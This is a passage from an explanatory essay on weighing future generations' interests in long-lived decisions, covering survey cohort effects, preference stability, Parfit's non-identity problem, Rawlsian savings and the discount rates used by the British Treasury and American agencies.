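One explanation is that people's support falls by 10 points every twenty years as they age, and nothing else is happening. In that case the 2065 survey will look the same. Alternatively, each generation could be 10 points more supportive than the one born twenty years earlier, while rising energy prices have lowered everyone's support by 10 points every twenty years. If prices stop rising in 2045, support will then climb as younger generations replace older ones. The two explanations fit both surveys perfectly, but their predictions for 2065 differ by 10 points.

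A bigger sample would not solve this problem. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that following the same people for years would not solve it either. Such a panel study would show that the 30-year-olds of 2025 had gone from 60% to 50% by the time they were 50, but not whether ageing or energy prices had changed their minds. Firebaugh could separate turnover from individual change in American attitudes to gender roles because doing so does not require knowing why the individuals changed.

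Researchers therefore must add assumptions from outside the data. Some assume that one of the effects is zero, which gives a precise answer whose accuracy depends on that assumption. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects with Bounding Analyses* describes a method that uses weaker assumptions and produces a range. In the example, a researcher might assume only that ageing never makes people keener to sell, and that later generations are no less keen than earlier ones. The cohort effect must then lie between 0 and 10 points for every twenty years, and trustees could plan for that whole range.

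The problem is worst for steady trends. Sudden changes are easier to interpret, and support among young American investors fell suddenly, from 85% in 2022 to 45% in 2025. The surveys defined "young" by birth year, so the group, which included people up to 41 in 2022 and up to 44 in 2025, was mostly the same generation throughout. Three years of ageing and the replacement of a few members could explain little of the fall. The remaining explanations are the events of those years and differences between the samples. Because the researchers did not follow the same individuals, we cannot tell from the surveys how much each contributed.

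### Do individuals change their minds?

Kiley and Vaisey's panel results fit settled dispositions better than active updating. With settled dispositions, people form a stable tendency early in life, and their answers vary around it. With active updating, people adjust their last answer in response to new experience, so changes last.

Three interviews with the same people are enough to tell whether they update their views or have settled dispositions. Suppose Anna answers yes and then no, while Ben answers no and then yes. If people update, Ben is more likely than Anna to say yes the third time, because only the latest answer matters. If they have settled dispositions, the two are equally likely to say yes, because each has said yes once.

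In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, most of the apparent changes of mind were short-lived or were measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a party, than in private attitudes.

These panels followed each person for only about four years, which seriously limits their use for planning thirty years ahead. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also objects that studies of short panels conflict with growing evidence from longer ones that attitudes change after major life events. It uses six long-running panels and a model that allows for both early influences and later change.

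Newer work suggests that the two sides were partly answering different questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that earlier studies asked whether people change and neglected how much. It covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, and measures how much of the lasting variation in answers comes from individuals changing rather than from initial differences between people. It finds that change within individuals is common but generally small. In the United States, such change is less common among college graduates.

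Small changes can still matter to a fund. If every member becomes slightly less keen on selling oil shares, a 52% majority for selling could become a minority, even though the keenest members would still be the keenest and most of the variation would still be between people.

### The same kidney patients, a few days later

An experiment on moral judgement shows that some changes in people's answers have nothing to do with values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank before diagnosis, how long they had been on the waiting list and any violent crimes they had committed.

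Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided. People who weighed more of the facts were less consistent, so some of the inconsistency came from careful thought about hard cases.

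The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact. Two models of the same person matched less often when more days separated the sessions, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some mismatches would appear even if nobody had changed, because 60 inconsistent answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely. But these errors should be no larger after ten days than after two, so the decline in matches over time is better evidence that people's reasoning changed than the mismatches alone.

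Participants changed in different ways. The more consistent ones came to rely more heavily on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or got tired and taken a shortcut. An AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues note that researchers cannot tell from a record of choices why people changed, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

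The researchers then trained AI models to predict the choices. They compared the 147 participants whose answers and estimated weights were both relatively stable with the 153 for whom both were unstable. Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's answers together. Its error rates for the two groups differed by 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models for both. The individual models also became less accurate for unstable participants as time passed after training, and this decline was clear in three of four tests.

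A more advanced model might do better, but people's inconsistency limits its accuracy. If someone departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, a system that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices over a few days, so the experiment provides little evidence about how doctors decide or how anyone's values change over a career.

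### From one survey to a 30-year commitment

The invented pension fund shows that a single survey can be equally consistent with a future majority for a decision and a future majority against it. When the fund polled its members in 2025, 42% supported selling the oil shares. Support will rise to 62% by 2045 if nobody changes their mind and newcomers are even more in favour. But members may instead become more cautious as they approach retirement. In that case, 30% of the 500 members who have belonged for more than twenty years by 2045 will be in favour, the same share as among their counterparts in 2025. With 60% of the 500 newer members in favour, overall support will be 45%.

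Trustees can learn more about the future when age groups agree than when they differ. If 70% of members at every age favour a policy, that majority will last as members grow older and new members with similar views join. Only a change that affects people of all ages, or newcomers who think differently, could overturn it. Kiley and Vaisey give an example of such a change. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, but three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey had dropped the question.

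One well-run survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what present members will want over the next few years, provided it covers a familiar issue and includes a realistic cost. It is weak evidence of what the membership will want in thirty years, when many of them will have gone. Trustees should use it as a starting point for considering a range of possibilities, and should not let an AI system treat it as a standing instruction.

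Asking the same members again would narrow the range, but two rounds are not enough. If each member gives a stray answer 10% of the time, 18% will appear to have switched sides between two surveys even though nobody has changed their mind. A third round would help separate lasting changes from stray answers, especially if members also gave their reasons. Interviewing a few hundred people every few years would cost little compared with a 30-year stake in a pipeline.

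## What is owed to people who do not yet exist?

Someone who joins a pension fund at 22 in 2041 is already about seven years old. Trustees who plan fifteen years ahead are therefore dealing almost entirely with people who are alive now, although some are too young to give useful views on oil shares. But if a structure is built now to last sixty years, almost everyone who will be under 60 in 2086 is still unborn, and the decision to build it may affect who is born.

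Some philosophers have argued that people who do not exist cannot have rights for anyone to violate. The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, is that future people will have rights once they exist, and that what we do today can violate those rights later. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) gives the example of a landowner who leaves a mantrap that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The landowner is to blame, although the child did not exist when he left the trap. A harder problem arises when a choice also determines who will exist.

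### Parfit's non-identity problem

Parfit compares two disasters. In the first, a lazy technician does not check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born either way, so the technician's laziness was worse for the victims.

In the second, a community chooses between two energy policies. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe. The choice looks just as bad as the technician's, but Parfit argues that it differs in one respect:

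1. Who someone is depends in practice on when their parents conceived them. If your mother had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child.
2. A major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Even the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.
3. These effects spread "like ripples in a pool". After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.
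4. The victims of the catastrophe have lives that are, on the whole, well worth living.
5. The Risky Policy is therefore not worse for them, because under the safe one they would never have existed.

If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the community did nothing wrong. Few philosophers can believe this, but it is hard to dispute that choices affect who is conceived. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that its Erasmus student exchange programme might have led to more than a million births, and most of those children would not have existed if their parents had stayed at home.

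Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, objects that Parfit's argument ignores how insignificant a policy is among the causes of anyone's existence. That may be a reason not to be grateful for the policy, but Parfit needs only the claim that different people would have been born without it. A tiny change in the timing of conception is enough to make that claim true.

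### Replies to the problem

Parfit himself replies that if the same number of people will live either way, an outcome is worse when its people have worse lives than the different people who could have existed instead. This view is impersonal because a choice can be worse without being worse for any particular person.

Parfit tests this on two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child. The second screens women before they conceive and advises those with a different condition to wait two months, until it passes. Each would prevent 1,000 cases of the same disability a year. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 disabled children a year can say that they would otherwise have been born without the disability. If it cancels the second, none of the disabled children can say this, because their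 parents would have waited and had different children. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, but he admitted that some people disagreed and that he had no familiar principle to persuade them with.

Parfit's principle also covers only cases where the number of people stays the same, and real policies usually change it. Extending the principle to aim for the greatest total well-being implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Aiming for the highest average avoids this, but makes it wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) later suggested that existence itself can benefit people. The Risky Policy would then be worse because it gives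 the people it creates a smaller benefit than the safe policy would have given others.

Other philosophers think a choice can wrong people without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes James Woodward's example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent accidentally saved Smith's life but still violated his rights. Similarly, people may have a right not to suffer radiation poisoning, even if they would not have existed without the policy that caused it.

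Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. Appeals to rights can also condemn too many choices. An enslaved couple whose child is certain to be enslaved would violate the child's right to freedom by having the child, yet it seems harsh to say that they do wrong. The community's choice may be different because it had a better option and the couple did not.

On the usual definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A related view, the threshold view, adds that an act can harm someone by leaving them below a level of well-being they ought to have, even if their only alternative was never to exist. This explains what is wrong with the Risky Policy, since people dying of radiation are below any plausible threshold. It does less to explain what is wrong with a policy that uses up resources and leaves later people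 much poorer but still comfortable.

If the threshold were the only test of harm, a thief who took a rich man's spare car would not harm him. Defenders can avoid this by also counting it as harm to make someone worse off than they would have been. On one natural reading, cancelling the programme for pregnant women is then worse than cancelling the other, because the affected children would be harmed in both ways. That contradicts Parfit's judgement that the two programmes are equally worthwhile, but it may be what many people believe.

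A few philosophers, notably David Heyd and David Boonin, accept that such choices wrong nobody. Boonin suggests that we resist this conclusion because low well-being is nearly always a sign that somebody has made someone worse off, and we overlook the rare exceptions. This explanation isn't very convincing, since many people who understand Parfit's argument still think the Risky Policy is wrong. But Heyd usefully points out that if a woman buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child, the glass may also injure a neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway.

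### Which long-lived decisions the problem affects

The non-identity problem hardly affects a pension fund's decisions for the next fifteen years, because nearly all the people concerned already exist. It also does not excuse neglect that has no effect on who is born, even if the damage comes much later. Managers who skip a dam's inspections, for example, cannot defend themselves by claiming that the people downstream would not otherwise have been born.

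A storm in Norfolk in 2075 would flood the homes of people over 49, who are alive today, and of younger people whose parents might never have met if the city had made a different decision about its sea wall. The harm to the older group is reason enough to take the flood risk seriously, whatever we conclude about the younger one. The question of what we owe people whose existence depends on our choices matters most for policies, such as the choice of an energy supply, that reshape daily life across a country and do their worst damage after everyone now living has died.

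Trustees have a further reason not to rely on it. In a footnote, Parfit says that his argument concerns general duties to benefit people and not to harm them, and does not apply to special relationships such as promising and political representation. A trustee's relationship to beneficiaries looks like one of these. The trustee owes a duty to whoever qualifies under the trust's terms. If trustees waste a fund in 2030, the members of 2090 therefore have a complaint as members, whoever they turn out to be.

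### How much must each generation save?

If we have duties to later people, we still need to know how much to give up for them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what rule people would agree on if they did not know which generation they belonged to. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) explains that Rawls's "just savings principle" would set the share of output a society saves at each level of wealth, though Rawls never gave figures. Poor societies would save a little and richer ones more, until they had secured just institutions. After that, people would only have to maintain those institutions and the wealth that supports them.

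By this standard, a country may have a duty to protect a city from the sea, since the city's institutions could not survive regular flooding, but it would have no duty to make later generations ever richer. Rawls thought a society could be just and good without first reaching a high standard of living.

Rawls had trouble explaining why the people choosing the savings rule would agree to save anything. They all belong to one generation, and he assumed they take no interest in others' welfare. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and no agreement can change that, so they seem to do best by saving nothing. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt, 2016) describes the general difficulty that justice as reciprocity does not seem to apply between generations that never overlap.

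Rawls first assumed that the people choosing principles of justice care about their descendants, so his argument presupposed concern for the future instead of deriving it. He later required them to choose a saving rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Someone who might belong to a late generation has good reason to want earlier ones to have saved, but the first generation would have to save without receiving anything. Picchio defends Rawls's method against this objection, but only by having people gamble on the best outcome, whereas Rawls usually has them guard against the worst. Picchio also concludes that they would choose a rule requiring continual economic growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

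Just savings also fits badly with Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. When a poor society saves, its poorest members go without so that later, richer generations can have more. Hansmann made the same complaint about university endowments. Rawls gave saving priority over the difference principle. Steven Wall argues in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* that the reasons for saving count against the difference principle and favour a less egalitarian one.

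### Enough for everyone, or equal weight?

Rawls's principle is one version of sufficiency, the view that it matters most that everyone has enough. Most defenders of sufficiency accept that people who have more than enough still have claims, but weaker ones. Sufficiency avoids an odd implication of requiring equality between generations, that it would be in one way bad for our descendants to be better off than we are. It is also less demanding than a rule of always favouring the worse off, which could require large sacrifices today for tiny gains to a huge number of later people.

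Critics say that any threshold is arbitrary. It also leaves a hard choice when not everyone can reach it, because the easiest way to increase the number of people who have enough is to help those just below the line and leave the poorest where they are. And sufficiency gives no reason to prefer a future in which people flourish far above the threshold to a future with no people at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice concedes this and suggests that we also have duties that do not correspond to anyone's rights, such as a duty not to destroy valuable things we inherited.

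Utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey gave everyone's welfare the same weight, whenever they live. Parfit (1983) defends the same position in *Energy policy and the further future*. Later effects are often less certain, and later people may be richer, but he argues that we should allow for those facts directly instead of using time as a substitute for them. Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed that a person's place in time is no reason to count their welfare for less.

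Giving future people's welfare equal weight can be extremely demanding. A project that reduces welfare by 100 units now and raises it by one unit a year is worthwhile if it lasts longer than a century, and if the benefits continued forever they would justify any sacrifice. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions, equal weight would require people to save at least two-thirds of their income, which he called an "unacceptable strain on the present generation". Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that we should then limit the sacrifice that anyone has to make. Treating later people as less important would misdescribe the objection, which is that the sacrifice is too large.

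### Partiality to one's own time

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ* (2019) defends giving later people less weight. Economists use δ for the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Mogensen argues that discounting in this way does not require thinking that a person's date of birth lowers their moral status. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but does not think that they have a lower status. Most of us think that parents may favour their children and, to a slightly lesser degree, their grandchildren. If so, concern can reasonably decline as descendants become more distant relatives, and time is a rough measure of that distance.

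Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. One was that family ties make no difference when we are inflicting serious harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since it seems worse to divert a runaway trolley towards your own child than towards a stranger. The other was that we owe some concern to complete strangers, so our concern for our descendants should never fall below that level. Mogensen accepts this limit. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, someone's welfare in 500 years would count for 1/1,710 as much as ours. That would be acceptable only if we would also put one of ourselves ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers excessive. He suggests the weight should never fall below 1/500. Over the sixty-year life of a sea wall, the same 1.5% rate would reduce the weight only to 41%.

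Family ties cannot justify caring less about future strangers than about present ones. A Canadian with no relatives in Bangladesh is equally unrelated to Bangladeshis living now and to those who will live in 2100. Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those about climate change, belong to everyone now alive. He imagines two mothers whose children are drowning alongside a third person. The mothers can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Together they have most reason to save their own two children, although neither has any reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. Similarly, humanity as a whole might have reason to favour the next generation, who are its children. He leaves open whether such a loose group can have reasons of its own.

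In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we should care less about well-being the further in the future it is, partly because of special duties and equality.

These arguments support some partiality by parents, and perhaps by governments acting together, but they give a pension trustee almost no support. The Ontario teachers of 2070 will mostly not be descendants of today's teachers, and the law requires trustees to set their personal loyalties aside. Mogensen also concedes that his view does not remove the threat of excessive sacrifice, because a very large future population could outweigh the present one even if each future person were given a weight of only 1/500.

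### Preferences, interests or capacities?

All these views need an account of what later people should have enough of, or an equal claim to. We can't simply give them what they want, because we don't know what that will be and our decisions will help to shape it.

Imagine a coastal town that must choose its flood defences in 2026. It can build a stone promenade over its salt marsh, or a bank further inland that leaves the marsh alone. Either would keep the town dry until 2086. Suppose forecasters can correctly predict what the residents of 2086 would think in each case.

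| Residents of 2086 | If the town builds the promenade | If the town keeps the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the promenade | 80% | 30% |
| Prefer the marsh | 20% | 70% |

**Satisfying predicted preferences.** Most residents will like whatever they inherit, so an instruction to give them what they will want supports both options. The council could choose the promenade because it would satisfy more people, 80% compared with 70% for the marsh. But the difference may exist only because people who have never seen the marsh don't miss it. The economist Amartya Sen called such attitudes adaptive preferences, which *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being* defines as preferences that people unconsciously adjust to the options available. Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, rejects preference satisfaction as the measure of what we owe future generations because people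 can get used to a damaged environment.

Defenders of preferences may reply that the residents do enjoy their promenade, and that it would be arrogant to call them mistaken. They could also count only the preferences of people who know about both options, but a resident who grew up beside the marsh and one who grew up on the promenade could know the same facts and still disagree. They might also be two different people, since sixty years is long enough for the decision to have changed who lives in the town by 2086.

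**Protecting basic interests.** The residents of 2086 will need safe, dry homes whatever they come to like. If engineers found that the promenade was likely to fail in 2070, the council should reject it, even if 80% of residents would love it until it collapsed. Basic interests therefore work well as a minimum standard, but they cannot decide between two safe options, such as the defences in this example.

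One answer is to leave future people the capacity to choose. A town that keeps its marsh can still build a promenade in 2050, but if it buries the marsh it may never get it back. This is a reason to keep the marsh that doesn't depend on predicting what later residents will like. It holds even if they turn out to be happy with the promenade, because their happiness does not show that they had a choice.

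The economist Robert Solow broadened this idea. He wrote in Resources' *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* that sustainability, if it means anything, must mean preserving "productive capacity for the indefinite future". On this view, we may use up oil or minerals as long as we replace them with something else. The promenade could then still be the better choice. If it were £50 million cheaper and the council invested the difference at 3% a year after inflation, the residents of 2086 would inherit about £295 million in today's money, to spend on whatever they valued by then.

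The ecological economist Herman Daly, in comments published with Jacobs and Skolimowski, agreed that we owe later people the capacity for welfare, not a guarantee of it, since they are free to use what we leave them in ways that make them miserable. But he thought that money and machines often cannot replace nature, because a fishing fleet is worthless without fish. The £295 million will not replace the marsh if local fish breed only there, but it may well be worth more than the marsh if there are hundreds like it along the coast.

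Capacity is the best of the three standards for decisions that last sixty years, provided that basic interests set a minimum. Predicted preferences are more useful over shorter periods, or when the decision itself will not affect what people want. A council that values capacity must still use the values of 2026 to judge which options are worth paying to keep open. It also cannot protect those options permanently. The residents of 2050 could bury the marsh, and the residents of 2086 would then grow up on the promenade.

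## How should a project weigh costs today against benefits in sixty years?

A coastal town that wants to leave its residents of 2086 a choice of waterfront still has to decide how much to spend on it in 2026. Governments usually decide this by discounting, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. If the yearly discount rate is *r*, a benefit of *B* in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. A project passes if the present value of its benefits exceeds that of its costs.

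Suppose a sea wall would prevent £100 million of flood damage in year 60, in today's money. That benefit is worth about £1.7 million now at a discount rate of 7%, £12.7 million at 3.5% and £30.5 million at 2%. A council that could build the wall for £10 million should go ahead at either of the lower rates and refuse at 7%, even if nobody disputes the facts about the wall, the sea or the houses.

One reason to discount future benefits is that money can earn a return. If a council invested £1.7 million at 7% after inflation, it would have about £100 million in sixty years, and could skip the wall and compensate the flooded householders in full. But somebody has to make the investment, leave it alone for sixty years and pay the proceeds to the householders. If the council spends the money on something else in 2026, it will have no fund to compensate them.

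### The Ramsey formula

The other main reason to discount is the one Hansmann gave for spending more of an endowment now, that later people may be richer. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928 how this affects the discount rate, and economists now usually write the result as

*r* = *δ* + *μg*

- *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly discount on later welfare that Mogensen defends.
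- *μ* (mu) measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If *μ* is 1, someone with twice the income gets half as much good from it, and if *μ* is 2, a quarter as much.
- *g* is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.

If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people in sixty years will be about 2.4 times as rich as we are. An extra pound will then do them 41% as much good as it does us if *μ* is 1, but only 17% as much if *μ* is 2. Pure time preference of 0.5% a year would reduce the weight given to that pound by a further quarter.

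Growth is an empirical question, though nobody can forecast it well for sixty years. Pure time preference is mainly an ethical question, and philosophers disagree about it. Some economists also include in *δ* the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. The remaining term, *μ*, is partly empirical and partly ethical. Economists can estimate it from how people save, insure themselves or tax one another, but using that estimate to weigh one generation against another is an ethical choice. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, recommends the same *μ*, 1.25, for comparing generations and for comparing rich and poor people alive today. At that value, an extra pound counts for 2.4 times as much if it goes to someone with half the income.

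A high *μ* reduces later people's claims if they are richer than us and increases them if they are poorer. Someone who cares a lot about inequality and expects the economy to shrink should therefore want to save more.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, preferred cuts that started modestly and grew. Their different discount rates explained most of the disagreement.

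| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (*δ*) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Fall in benefit as people get richer (*μ*) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (*g*) | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Present value of £100 million in year 60 | £43 million | £4 million |

Stern, like Parfit, gave later people's welfare equal weight, discounting it by 0.1% a year only to account for the risk of human extinction. Nordhaus thought that an economist advising a government should not impose such a moral view, and he chose a discounting method that matched the returns people actually earn on investments. In a 2007 review of Stern's work, he imagined a climate problem that would permanently reduce world consumption by 0.1% from 2200. Under Stern's assumptions, people alive today should be willing to give up 56% of one year's consumption to prevent it, which Nordhaus thought absurd.

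Nordhaus also put Stern's values into his own climate model, which raised the best carbon price for 2015 from $35 to $360 a ton. He then kept Stern's near-zero *δ* but raised *μ* to about 3, so that the model again matched market returns, and the price fell back to $36. Someone who gives future people equal weight could therefore still agree with Nordhaus on policy if they object strongly enough to poorer people making sacrifices for richer ones. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who did not object to Stern's *δ*, criticised him for setting *μ* too low.

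Stern's supporters reply that market returns show how living people treat their own savings. People who will be born in 2070 cannot buy or sell bonds today, and a worker who saves little for retirement has not expressed a view on how much the country should spend on sea walls.

The two approaches suit different decisions. If a government has already decided how much to set aside for the residents of 2086, it should not put the money into a wall that returns 1.4% a year when it could earn 5.5% elsewhere and pass the proceeds on to them. Market returns are the right guide to that choice but a poor guide to how much the government should set aside, which depends on what we owe later people and on whether the proceeds of any alternative investment would reach them.

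### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for distant years

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that someone who does not know the right discount rate should use a lower one for the distant future than for the next few years. Suppose a council thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 7%, and wants to know the expected present value of a £100 million benefit in year 60. It should average the present values at the two rates, rather than average the rates themselves to get 4.5%, which would give a present value of £7.1 million.

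| Years ahead | £100 million at 2% | £100 million at 7% | Average | Single rate that gives the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £82.0 million | £50.8 million | £66.4 million | 4.2% |
| 60 | £30.5 million | £1.7 million | £16.1 million | 3.1% |
| 200 | £1.9 million | about £130 | £1.0 million | 2.4% |

At a high discount rate, a distant benefit is worth so little today that it adds little to the average. The average therefore depends more on the lower rate as the horizon lengthens.

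The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same uncertainty seems to support the opposite conclusion if we work forwards. A pound invested for sixty years grows to £3.28 at 2% or £57.95 at 7%. The average is about £30.60, which implies a rate of 5.9%, and this rate rises as the horizon lengthens. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010 by accounting for how much people will value the money in each case, which both methods ignore. High returns tend to come with a rich future, in which an extra pound matters less. With that correction the two methods agree, and the rate falls as the horizon lengthens, provided the uncertainty is lasting. If good and bad years came at random, the long-run average would be fairly predictable and the rate would barely fall.

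Historical data give only limited support for a steep decline in the discount rate. Freeman and Groom used British consumption figures from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the discount rate much. The possibility that growth will fall permanently has a larger effect. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century. On that basis, Freeman and Groom estimate that the discount rate for a benefit a century away should be 0.75 percentage points lower than the rate for the near future, with little further decline after that.

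### The rates that governments use

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* is the manual that British government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. For more than twenty years its main discount rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with *μ* set at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. From 2003 it also applied lower rates to distant years.

Critics complained that this rate "unfairly undermines" long-term schemes, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom's review in December 2025. In September 2026, Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* reported that the main rate would fall to 3%, and the change took effect with the Budget on 28 October. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations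 in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026).

| | Previous British rates | Recommended for standard projects | Recommended for "social insurance" projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Years 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Years 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of £100 million in year 60 | £14.7 million | £19.6 million | £47.5 million |

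The recommended 3% has a different basis from the old 3.5%. Freeman and Groom kept *δ* at 0.5%, raised *μ* to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5%. They then subtracted 0.5 points because a small chance of economic disaster gives society more reason to save. The result is 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with the return on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey of experts and other countries' practice. They added the last 1% for risk, because many projects, such as a railway, produce most of their benefit when the economy is doing well and people need it least.

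The old allowance of 1% a year for catastrophe was hard to defend. It combined the chance of a disaster that wiped out a project's benefits with individual deaths and the risk that projects would become obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. If it had covered only such disasters, it would have implied a 45% chance of one within sixty years.

Social insurance projects are those that help most when society is in serious trouble. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparations and defences against major terrorist attacks as examples. A new Thames barrier might qualify too, if a London flood would damage the whole British economy, and its benefits in year 60 would then count for 2.4 times as much. The Treasury would have to approve each exception, so how an official classifies a project could matter more than the change from 3.5% to 3%.

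Flood projects have also used more than one discount rate at a time. The government guidance *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping* applied the standard 3.5% to property and 1.5% to risks to life and health. Freeman and Groom recommend a single rate, with the money value of health rising by about 2% a year because people spend more to protect their health as they get richer. The result is almost the same, but it is clearer why a life saved in 2086 keeps more of its value than a house.

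A lower discount rate gives more weight to distant costs as well as distant benefits. The 2026 change raised the present value of what Britain will pay Mauritius over 99 years under their agreement on the Chagos Islands. A minister explained in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) that the payments had not changed and still averaged £101 million a year in today's money. A level payment of that size for 99 years is worth about £2.8 billion at 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%. The same effect makes a nuclear power station look worse if its owners must pay to dismantle it a century later.

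The United States has moved in the other direction. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to assess regulations at both 3%, which approximated the return on government debt, and 7%, the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2%, which fell further for distant effects. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 guidance. Under that guidance, £100 million in year 60 is worth either £17 million or £1.7 million today, and politicians can quote whichever figure suits them. Agencies may add a lower rate when the effects reach later generations. The Army Corps of Engineers, which is planning Norfolk's sea wall, uses a different rate for its water projects. That rate follows the yield on long-dated government bonds, cannot move by more than a quarter of a percentage point a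 year, and was 3% in the 2025 fiscal year.

### Should officials show more than one rate?

The British Treasury's February 2026 guidance asked for an additional test of projects at several discount rates, and the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) added this test to the rules for roads and railways. Four months after the Treasury's guidance, Freeman and Groom advised the Treasury to drop such tests and use one rate for any given length of time and level of risk. For projects that affect several generations, they recommended that officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

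A single official rate stops departments from picking whichever one justifies a favourite project, but it also hides how uncertain that rate is. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range for each term in their formula. Before the addition for risk, the lowest rate these ranges allow is 0% and the highest is 3.1%, so a benefit of £100 million in year 60 could be worth between £16 million and £100 million today. These extremes are unlikely, but changing *δ* alone from 0.5% to zero, a purely ethical choice, would raise the benefit's value from £30.5 million to £40.9 million. Publishing the yearly figures is therefore a good idea, because a minister can see, without first accepting anyone's value of *δ*, that a wall costs people in the 2020s and helps people in the 2080s.

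### When patient and impatient people share a project

A declining discount rate can lead a government to change its plans even when it has learned nothing new. Under the recommended British rates, a benefit of £102.7 million in year 41 is better than one of £100 million in year 40, because officials discount the extra year at 2.5%. Fifteen years later, both dates are less than thirty years away. If officials then apply the same schedule afresh, they discount the extra year at 3% and prefer the earlier benefit.

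This need not happen when the decline comes from uncertainty, because by then officials should know more about growth and can update the whole schedule. The problem is harder to avoid when a planner averages the views of people who differ in patience.

A hypothetical port authority can either open a small terminal in 2046, giving everyone in the town a benefit of 10 units, or open a larger one in 2051, giving everyone 12. Half the townspeople multiply a benefit by 0.90 for each year they must wait, and the other half by 0.98. In this example, newcomers are divided in the same way, and the authority gives the two groups equal weight.

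| | Small terminal, seen from 2026 | Large terminal, seen from 2026 | Small terminal, seen from 2046 | Large terminal, seen from 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient group (0.90) | 1.22 | 0.86 | 10 | 7.09 |
| Patient group (0.98) | 6.68 | 7.24 | 10 | 10.85 |
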